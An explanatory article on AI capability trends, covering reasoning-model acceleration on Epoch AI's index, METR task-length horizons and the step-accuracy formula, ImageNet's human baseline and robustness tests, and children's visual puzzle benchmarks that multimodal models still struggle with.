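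This gave developers a new way to use compute, but it also has diminishing returns. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* points out that OpenAI's chart of the effect had a logarithmic axis for compute and an ordinary axis for performance, so each equal gain in performance required multiplying the compute again. OpenAI also left the amounts off the compute axis, so outsiders couldn't tell how much compute the best results required. However, multiplying a small budget by ten is cheap, and in 2024 developers had only begun to spend money on this kind of training.

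Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record-setting models without reasoning, which gained 6 points a year, and another to those with reasoning, which gained 14. The reasoning line also started higher. In September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, it was at 137.3, against about 132.6 for the older trend. That gap equals about nine months of progress at the old rate, which is far too small to count as even a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. By June 2026 the reasoning line had reached 162, while the older trend would have reached about 144 if it had continued. About three quarters of that 18-point difference came from the reasoning line's steeper slope. AlexNet had a similar effect on image recognition.

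In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI checked whether the data justified using two lines. It compared eight candidate curves, including a single straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. A flexible curve can fit past data well by matching its noise, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, measured the curve's errors over the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the process.

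Epoch did this for four measures and found that progress had clearly accelerated on three: the ECI, METR's time horizon (which tracks the length of tasks that models can finish), and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Fitting a separate line to each of the two types of model gave the best predictions overall across these three. Epoch found the acceleration however it selected and spaced the data, including when it used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But several accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so the results don't show whether progress will stay at the new pace or keep speeding up.

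WeirdML V2 was the exception, since a single straight line fitted its scores best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers hadn't trained their models for such conditions. The WeirdML data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real acceleration.

The other three measures lean heavily towards programming and mathematics. Computers can easily check answers in both fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and companies had targeted them. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. The three measures also overlap, since the ECI includes mathematics and programming tests, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated measures would be.

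Reasoning may account for less of the acceleration than the two trend lines suggest. Epoch AI's older trend averages the year before Claude 3 Opus, when record holders gained 0.3 points, with the year after it, when they gained 11. The second figure is not much lower than the 14 points a year for reasoning models. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, the month of Marcus's essay and five months before the first reasoning model. Neither calculation can date the change precisely, because each depends on a few record-setting models. But the flat year seems to have ended before reasoning models arrived, and leaving it out would make the change in trend look much smaller. Epoch AI also acknowledges that developers made several changes within a few months, including more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer, and that its split doesn't isolate the effect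 of any one of them.

The new pace has continued since then, with pauses. Fable 5 set its record on 9 June 2026, and nearly three months later no model in Epoch AI's data had beaten it, while the trend line had risen to 165. In August, this pause could have looked like a plateau. GPT-6 Astra then scored 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That was within the range Epoch had projected for any date that autumn. Its central projection for mid-November was 168, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174.

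Astra holds the record for overall score but was not the best model for every kind of work. Lee gives it 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead with 167.

### How the forecasts turned out

Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check, have risen too much to look like a plateau on any plausible scale. The best score was 2% before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, scored below 10% on the hardest tier. By June 2026, Fable 5 was scoring 87% on the three easier tiers and 88% on the hardest, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

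Forecasters had predicted the first part of this rise reasonably well a year ahead. Epoch AI reviewed a survey of predictions for 2025 and found the median forecast for FrontierMath almost exactly right, at 40% against an actual 40.7%. The median forecasts were also fairly close on tests of programming and computer use, but the one for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low.

FrontierMath scores are now nearing the maximum as well. After Fable 5's result, at most 13 points remain to be gained, so the curve will soon have to flatten.

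In his essay, Marcus correctly observed that no model had clearly surpassed GPT-4 in thirteen months. He also forecast that this marked the end of rapid progress, and that forecast failed within months. He had worded it cautiously, calling his first chart "tentative evidence" and warning only that a wall "may finally be approaching". Still, he read the flat year as a sign of diminishing returns, and the models of the next two years don't fit that reading.

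He also suggested that OpenAI's $86 billion valuation might one day look like that of WeWork, the office rental company whose value collapsed. But a share sale in October 2025 valued OpenAI at $500 billion.

In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (February 2025) made a narrower claim, that pure scaling had failed to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of things people can, despite around half a trillion dollars of investment. Reasoning models don't refute this, because developers trained them in a new way as well as making them larger. GPT-4.5's results support it to some extent. But the claim is little help in predicting how fast AI will improve, since no company has to rely on scaling alone. Even the slowdown in pretraining may have been temporary, since OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen faster since February 2026.

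In another reply, Marcus said he had correctly predicted that the leading models would be close in ability, since DeepSeek had more or less matched o1 and OpenAI had been forced to cut its prices. He conceded that in his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" he had not anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing reports from web sources, might work. The leading models have stayed close, which shows that no company has a lasting lead, but this is poor evidence of a plateau because it doesn't show how fast the models are improving. In July 2026 Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were within 1.5 points of one another on the ECI, and all three were about 35 points above GPT-4.

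His warning about benchmarks has held up better. In 2024 he wrote that few benchmarks capture the complexity of the real world, and that models could reach the top of every existing test and still have a long way to go. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index.

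## Small gains in accuracy and the length of tasks models can finish

Most of the tests behind claims of a plateau consist of short questions. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that such tests can show smaller and smaller gains while the length of the tasks a model can finish grows very fast. They think task length may be the better guide to economic value, since employers often pay people for their time.

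### The horizon formula

Suppose a task has many steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting two right is p × p, and the chance of getting t right is p^t. The horizon length H is the number of steps at which this chance has fallen to a chosen success rate s:

p^H = s

Taking logarithms gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so:

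H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

With s at 50%, the formula gives these lengths.

| Accuracy per step | Errors per 1,000 steps | Horizon length in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 7 |
| 99% | 10 | 69 |
| 99.5% | 5 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 693 |

Raising accuracy per step from 90% to 99% adds 62 steps to the length of task a model can finish. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 624, though that gain would hardly show on a chart of test scores.

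For high accuracies, the horizon H is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the errors doubles the horizon. If a long task consisted of classifying images, a classifier that improved from 90% accuracy to 95%, 97.5% and 98.75% would have horizons of about 7, 14, 27 and 55 steps. A steady decline in log error is therefore equivalent to exponential growth in horizon length, which, unlike accuracy, has no upper limit.

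The arithmetic first became popular as an argument against language models. In a debate at New York University in March 2023, Yann LeCun, who had trained the digit-reading networks of 1989, showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model produces text one token at a time.) With 99% accuracy per step, a model would finish a task of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. But at 99.9% it would succeed 37% of the time, and at 99.99% about 90%. LeCun's conclusion follows if accuracy stays where it is, but the formula doesn't show whether developers can keep cutting the error rate, which would support the optimistic conclusion.

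### The running-sum experiment

Long tasks usually require planning and knowledge as well as execution. Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure only how reliably a model carries out a plan, so they supplied the plan and the necessary knowledge. Each model got a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, it received one of the words, looked up its number and added it to a running sum. The models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

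The team tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion weights. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even so, the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting every answer right by turn 15. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until about turn 69.

Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, even though their extra knowledge didn't help with this task and accuracy on the first turn was already close to perfect. Sinha and colleagues saw no sign that this benefit shrank as models got larger. They didn't fit a scaling law because they had at most four model sizes from any one family.

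### Errors that lead to more errors

The models fell short of the formula because their accuracy dropped as the task went on. One possible reason was that the text they had to work from grew longer. Another was that this text included their earlier wrong answers, and a model trained to predict the most likely next text might follow a series of wrong answers with another.

To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up ones that contained a chosen share of errors. They then measured accuracy on turn 100, counting an answer as correct if the model had added the right number to the previous sum, even if that sum was wrong. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect the team calls self-conditioning.

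Making models larger solved the problem of length but not the problem of earlier errors. Models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect on turn 100 after an error-free history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. The accuracy of Qwen3 reasoning models on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer rather than a likely continuation. It may also have helped that they worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers, since deleting the history helped ordinary models too.

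A last test measured the largest number of words the models could receive at once and add up with at least 80% accuracy. Large models that had to answer immediately, such as DeepSeek-V3, couldn't manage more than six. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, managed over 100.

| Reasoning model | Steps at 80% success | Accuracy per step implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
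| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

If the formula held exactly, a fivefold difference in task length between GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet would come from a gap of 0.04 percentage points in accuracy per step, which is too small for any ordinary short test to detect.

### How METR measures task length

METR's time horizon measures length by how long a task takes a skilled person, which makes it possible to compare very different kinds of work. In January 2026 the test suite had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve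 to the results:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives most of the values below, and Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the one for Claude Opus 4.6.

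| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

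The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she thought this guess was much too low.

In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

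### The limits of the time horizon

The horizon measures task difficulty, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works on its own for two hours. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also says that the human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. An employee who already knows the code would often need less time, so an eight-hour horizon often represents less than a day of that employee's work.

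METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its tasks are much cleaner than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR rates tasks on sixteen factors that make work messy, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an average of 3.2, with no task above 8. Models did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole.

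Time horizons are hard to measure when they are very long or when the required success rate is very high. METR called values above 16 hours unreliable with its January suite. That suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. METR doesn't publish a horizon for 99% success because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, so the users who most need reliability learn little from the chart.

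Mistakes in the human times affect the doubling time less than the horizons themselves. If every task really took people twice as long, every horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, found that accounting for uncertain human times and failed human attempts changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The choice of tasks affects the trend more. When METR changed its task suite in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

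Equal multiples of human time may not be equal increases in difficulty for a model either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Leading models moved through the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the chart may exaggerate how fast they improved in those two years.

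### Real steps are not alike

METR's data show that real tasks are poorly described as a series of independent, equally hard steps. When GPT-5 attempted tasks near its horizon, it always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model would succeed about half the time on any task whose length equals its horizon, and six attempts at such a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. Most of GPT-5's failures came from something in the particular task that it couldn't do, rather than from chance slips.

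Small gains in accuracy do less to lengthen the tasks a model can finish when some steps are much harder than others. A model that gets each of 99 easy steps right 99.99% of the time, and one hard step right half the time, finishes the whole task 49.5% of the time. Halving its errors on the easy steps raises this to 49.8%, so nearly all further progress depends on the hard step.

Models also do better on long tasks than a constant error rate would predict. If a model with a constant error rate finished half of all one-hour tasks, it would finish 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour ones. METR's curve gives 33% and 20% when β is 1. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) points out that this curve is more flexible partly because it has an extra adjustable parameter, so a better fit alone proves little. But Toby Ord, who first proposed the constant error rate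 for METR's tasks, later concluded that the rate falls as a task goes on.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the curve. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 10% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 90% chance. The model then completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. The overall failure rate drops from 50% in the first hour to 18% in the second, even though the rate within each group stays constant, because most of the hard tasks fail in the first hour. Zhao proves that the same curve could even come from error rates that rise within every task.

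He then tested whether a step's difficulty depends on the length of the task around it. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, he asked for a certain number of steps and then for twice as many, and compared accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. Accuracy was lower in the longer version every time. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to cause the largest part of the drop. Reasoning may have removed the harm from earlier mistakes in the running-sum test, but accuracy still depended on length.

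The assumption that one mistake makes the whole attempt fail is too pessimistic for many tasks. A programmer can run the code, see that it fails and fix it. If a model makes one error in a hundred steps but finds and repairs nine tenths of its errors, only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected error, and its horizon grows from 69 steps to 693. A model that repairs its mistakes could therefore finish far longer tasks without becoming more accurate at any single step. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for such repairs.

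### A running sum is not a job

The running sum isn't a long task by METR's definition. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. People could also split up a list of 2,176 numbers and add the partial sums. METR's long tasks are more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem. Sinha and colleagues present success on their test as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

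METR's November update included work that depends on judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. By Faisal's account, though, METR put Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

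*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam's extrapolations from METR's chart, made with the help of the Epoch Capabilities Index, were 33 and 41 times longer. The size of the gap is uncertain because it depends on extrapolated horizons and on tasks that employees chose, some of which may have been impossible. Still, a gap that large is hard to explain by those problems alone, and it is consistent with METR's own warnings about clean tasks.

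### The part of the argument that holds

Sinha and colleagues are right that a flattening score on a short test is poor evidence that models have stopped getting better at long tasks. OpenAI's scores on MMLU rose by less than four points between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. Over the same two years, the longest time horizon of any OpenAI model rose from 3.5 minutes to two hours, with o3. The comparison isn't perfect, since o3 is a reasoning model and GPT-4.1 isn't, but MMLU scores would have been little help in predicting a 35-fold increase.

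They suggest more tentatively that further spending on compute may therefore be worth the cost, but this claim has much less support. If the error rate per step falls with compute C according to a power law with exponent b, the horizon grows in proportion to C^b. For any b below 1, each extra FLOP still adds less length than the one before. Ten times as much compute would make the horizon 3.2 times longer if b were 0.5, but only 12% longer if b were 0.05. Nobody has measured b for real tasks, and the running-sum experiment covered too few model sizes to estimate it.

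## What image tests measured after machines passed the human score

Machines passed the human score on ImageNet in February 2015, when *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, by Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft Research, reported a top-5 error of 4.94%, against a human error of 5.1%. To test whether this meant computers could recognise objects better than people, researchers have since rebuilt ImageNet, corrected its labels, photographed objects from odd angles and, most recently, given models puzzles meant for young children.

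### One person's error rate

The human error rate of 5.1% came from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues had two people practise on ImageNet photographs and then label test photographs at about one a minute. They saw each photograph next to a list of all 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures per category, and could choose five labels.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Practice photographs | 500 | 100 |
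| Test photographs | 1,500 | 258 |
| Person's top-5 error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's top-5 error on the same photographs | 6.8% | 5.8% |

The date when machines reached human level therefore depends on which person they are compared with. Clarifai's 11.7% in 2013 was better than the second person's score. The first person's sample of 1,500 photographs only places their true error rate between about 4.1% and 6.3%, so Microsoft's 4.94% in 2015 was effectively a tie. ResNet's 3.57% later that year was clearly better.

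Most of the first person's 76 mistakes had little to do with eyesight. Twenty-eight were confusions between very similar categories, such as breeds of dog, of which ImageNet includes 120. Another 18 happened because the person hadn't realised that the right category was on the list. GoogLeNet was much better at telling breeds apart but often missed small or thin objects. The first person and his colleagues warned that their result didn't mean machines were better than people at recognising objects in general.

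In 2020 Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues compared people and models more fairly in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. They trained five people for the task and accepted several correct answers per photograph. Only that year's best models matched the best of the five people. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, which leave out the dog breeds, people still scored about four points higher than the models.

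### Rebuilding and relabelling ImageNet

By the late 2010s, researchers had spent years tuning their designs to the same ImageNet photographs, so the scores might have reflected quirks of that one test. Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by making a second test. They collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, ten per category, and followed the original procedure as closely as they could, including using crowd workers to confirm that each photograph fitted its category.

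Top-1 accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points on the new test, which Recht and his colleagues equate to about five years of progress. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model they tested fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. Later models lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones. They should have lost more if researchers had only been adapting their systems to the old photographs.

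The size of the drop is harder to interpret. When Recht's team kept only photographs that nearly every worker had accepted, the drop disappeared. Logan Engstrom and colleagues (2020) showed that noise in the workers' votes had let in photographs that were harder than they seemed. Correcting for this explained all but 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop. But Shankar's five people did equally well on the old and new photographs, while every model did worse. The new photographs seem to have been harder in a way that affects machines much more than people.

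In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Lucas Beyer and colleagues relabeled the 50,000 validation photographs. They had several models propose labels and asked people which ones fitted, so a photograph could have several correct labels instead of one.

Under the new labels, recent models' gains were substantially smaller than the published ones, while the large improvements of earlier years shrank much less. The original labels matched the new ones only about 90% of the time, slightly less often than the best models did. Some of the late progress on ImageNet had apparently come from predicting which of several objects in an image the original annotators would name.

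### Backgrounds and textures

A system can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. If most photographs of cows show grass, a network can score well by detecting grass. Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2020) call this shortcut learning, in which a network learns a rule that works on the standard test but fails under other conditions.

In an earlier experiment, Geirhos and his co-authors made images whose shape and texture disagreed, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. When people named one of the two, they chose the shape 96% of the time, compared with 22% for ResNet-50. After training on images whose textures had been replaced with the styles of random paintings, the same network chose the shape 81% of the time, so it could learn to use shape, but ordinary ImageNet training did little to encourage this.

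Kai Xiao and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test with backgrounds. By choosing the most misleading background for each object, they made models misclassify up to 88% of the photographs, even when the models recognised the object by itself. They also found that more accurate models relied less on the background, so a higher ImageNet score did reflect some real improvement.

Scores fell most on ObjectNet, a test that Andrei Barbu and colleagues released in 2019. They paid people to photograph household objects at home and told them which room to use, where to point the camera from and how to turn the object, so a chair might be lying on its back on a bed. The set has 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. On the shared categories, models scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. Ali Borji (2020) recovered 10 to 15 of those points, largely by showing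 the models only the object, but agreed that the remaining drop was severe.

### From classifiers to multimodal models

Much of this weakness came from the training data. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training makes the two lists similar when a caption belongs to an image and different when it doesn't. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a short phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest match.

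CLIP and ResNet-101 both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, though only ResNet-101, a conventional classifier, had trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. On ObjectNet, which consists of photographs of ordinary household objects, CLIP scored 72.3% and ResNet-101 scored 32.6%, so by then the ImageNet score was a poor guide to how well a system would recognise things elsewhere.

Multimodal language models take images as well as text, so a user can ask any question about an image instead of choosing from fixed categories. A typical design cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a visual token. A transformer then processes the visual tokens along with the text tokens. Some developers add vision to a finished language model. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model that learned vision and language together, from about 15 trillion mixed visual and text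 tokens.

These models are good at many practical visual tasks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right place to click in screenshots of professional software. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 76.9%. On a test of transcribing sheet music for string quartets, the score rose from 0.19 to 0.84 (1 is perfect). Models have also improved quickly on specialised charts, such as survival curves and contour maps. Surge AI reports scores of 45% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 71% for GPT-6 Astra and 71.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

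Scores on exam-style questions with images are also high, but harder to interpret. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions. It also cites an earlier finding that a model could get 42.9% without seeing the images, so part of the score can come from knowledge and clues in the text.

### Puzzles for young children

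Chen and his colleagues wanted a test that depended only on seeing. They started from textbooks and developmental tests for children under 12, and collected 388 questions that need almost no knowledge or reading. In one question, tangled lines join a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to coloured bins, and the test-taker has to work out which item goes in which bin. Other questions involve counting the blocks in a stack or finding the piece that fills a gap in a pattern.

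Of the models Chen's team tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest at 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 34.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. The team also gave 20 of the questions to 80 children, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most models scored below the average three-year-old, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds. The comparison with children is rough because it uses so few questions and pupils from only one school.

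*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, gave similar results. It has ten kinds of task with 50 multiple-choice questions each, including reading a clock, finding a shape hidden among crossing lines and counting the legs on an animal that has too many. Three children aged six and seven averaged 95.3 out of 100, while GPT-5 scored 67.3 and GPT-4o scored 40.1. GPT-5 did best on visual memory (82) and worst on tracking (48), which includes following a line. When shown a cat with five legs, models often answered four.

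Wang's team also reports that making models larger didn't reliably help, and calls this a "Scaling Law Paradox". The evidence for this is thin, because the test has 500 questions and chance alone can move a score by about four points either way. Scores for the Qwen3-VL family went from 34.3 to 38.6 and then 36.3 as size grew from 4 to 8 to 30 billion weights. On BabyVision, the largest Qwen3-VL model, with 235 billion weights, scored 22.2%, against 13.1% for the one with 8 billion. Larger size brought small gains in both tests. By comparison, GPT-5 scored 27 points higher than GPT-4o, which is only fifteen months older.

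### Counting, tracing and comparing

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, built the hardest of these tests for machines, ActiveVision. They argue that people rarely take in a complicated scene at a glance. We look at one part, form a guess, and look again somewhere else to check it. ActiveVision has 17 kinds of task that require this, in three groups:

- **Scanning**, for example counting the separate areas of grassland in an aerial photograph.
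- **Tracing**, for example following a rope through all its crossings and listing the labelled points it passes.
- **Comparing**, for example counting the fabric patches with exactly the same outline as a paper template.

A program draws the geometry with random positions, shapes and curves, so the correct answer is known exactly. An image generator then turns the drawing into a realistic picture. The randomness keeps a model from summarising the picture in words and working from the summary. Even twenty scattered dots have 190 pairwise relations, far too many for a short description.

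GPT-5.5 had the highest score of any model, with 9 of 85 questions right, or 10.6%, and got none right on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 got 3 right. Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per question. With only 85 questions, GPT-5.5's true accuracy could be from about 6% to 19%, still far below the human average.

Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to the maximum increased the number of correct answers only from two to nine, while the cost per question rose nearly a hundredfold. GPT-5.5 also got two right when it saw the questions without the pictures, so with reasoning turned off, the pictures added nothing to its score.

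ActiveVision gives no credit for near misses, such as a count that is off by one or a list with one wrong label. This makes the models look somewhat worse than they are, but it can't explain the tracing results. The shortest routes had six steps, so a model that got each step right 80% of the time would still complete about a quarter of them. In 270 attempts at the three tasks that asked for an ordered list, none of the models completed a route, and most went wrong within the first two steps. In counting tasks, models missed a larger share of the items as the picture became more crowded. When asked to name the differences between two panels, GPT-5.5 at its higher effort settings nearly always answered that there were none.

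Zhang and his colleagues also let models write and run their own image-processing code. This table compares their results with July 2026 BabyVision scores for models using Python, published by Kimi (2026), the AI brand of the Chinese company Moonshot.

| | ActiveVision, no tools | ActiveVision, with code | BabyVision, with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% | 81.2% |
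| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% | 90.5% |

The BabyVision column shows the best score on a test of elementary vision rising from 49.7% in January, without code, to 90.5% six months later, close to the adults' 94.1%. It's unclear how much of the gain came from better visual perception, since a model can use code to enlarge part of an image or measure a shape. On ZeroBench, another set of hard visual questions, Python doubled Fable 5's score from 23% to 46%, according to Kimi's figures.

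Code was less reliable on ActiveVision because the realistic textures caused it to misclassify parts of the images. In one maze, a program labeled a shadowed hedge as a path, and the model accepted the impossible route even though the mistake was visible in its own marked-up picture. The coding agents also took 12 to 15 minutes and cost $2.74 to $7.63 per question.

### Why models miss what children see

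Chen's team blames a loss of fine detail. They think a person compares two outlines directly, while a model turns them into something like verbal descriptions and compares those. They quote a model's reasoning about a missing puzzle piece, which describes one option as having a "shoulder" and another as having a narrow "neck". Both descriptions are loosely true of the picture, but neither is precise enough to pick the piece that fits.

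Wang's team suspects that the errors come from splitting images into patches. If each patch is 16 pixels wide, a line across an image 1,600 pixels wide passes through at least 100 of them, and the model has to work out that all the fragments belong to the same line. Where two lines cross, it can easily follow the wrong one.

Both explanations are plausible, but neither team tested its own by changing how a model encodes images. Some results also suggest that patches can't be the whole problem. On one BabyVision task, which involves following lines through crossings, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 83.3%, while Claude Opus 4.5 and several other models scored zero. These models probably all use patches or something similar, so differences in training or resolution must matter a good deal.

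The most direct evidence that models misread images comes from *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which sorts 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models by cause. In questions about still images, 66% of the wrong answers began with the model misreading the picture, such as by getting an object's orientation wrong or assuming that two objects line up in space because they overlap in the picture. An AI model, Claude Opus 5, did the sorting, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Running the models as agents with tools reduced nearly every type of error by 19 to 37%, but they made the overlap mistake as often as before.

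Models can fail visual puzzles at the planning stage, so a low score doesn't prove that they can't see the puzzle. *Lost in the Grid* (2026) tested each stage of solving a board puzzle separately. A small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, located things correctly 83.3% of the time when it got the board as text, but 23.3% when it got a picture. The two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1, scored above 86% on every such check in both formats, but still failed many of the full puzzles.

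### The newest models

Zhang's team used ActiveVision to test models from the first half of 2026, before GPT-6 and Gemini 4 came out. Later tests show rapid but uneven improvement. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which measures how reliably models answer, reports scores on its vision questions for two recent pairs of models.

| Model | Vision score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.9% | 62.0 to 85.0% |
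| GPT-6.2 Astra | 90.2% | 82.4 to 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30.5% | 18.7 to 42.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62.4% | 49.0 to 75.3% |

Fable's score doubled from one minor version to the next, so fixing the weakness probably doesn't require an entirely new kind of model. The two versions were only about 12 points apart on mathematics and algorithms, at 70.8% and 83.3%. The leading models' scores still differ more on vision than on the exam's other subjects.

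Counting remains a common weak point. *HumanSightBench* (2026) covers 21 visual abilities with 2,876 questions. For 16% of the questions, none of the first eight models tested gave a correct answer in three attempts. Among the counting questions, the share was 61.8%. GPT-6 Astra, added later, came first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities, though it did worse than Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception.

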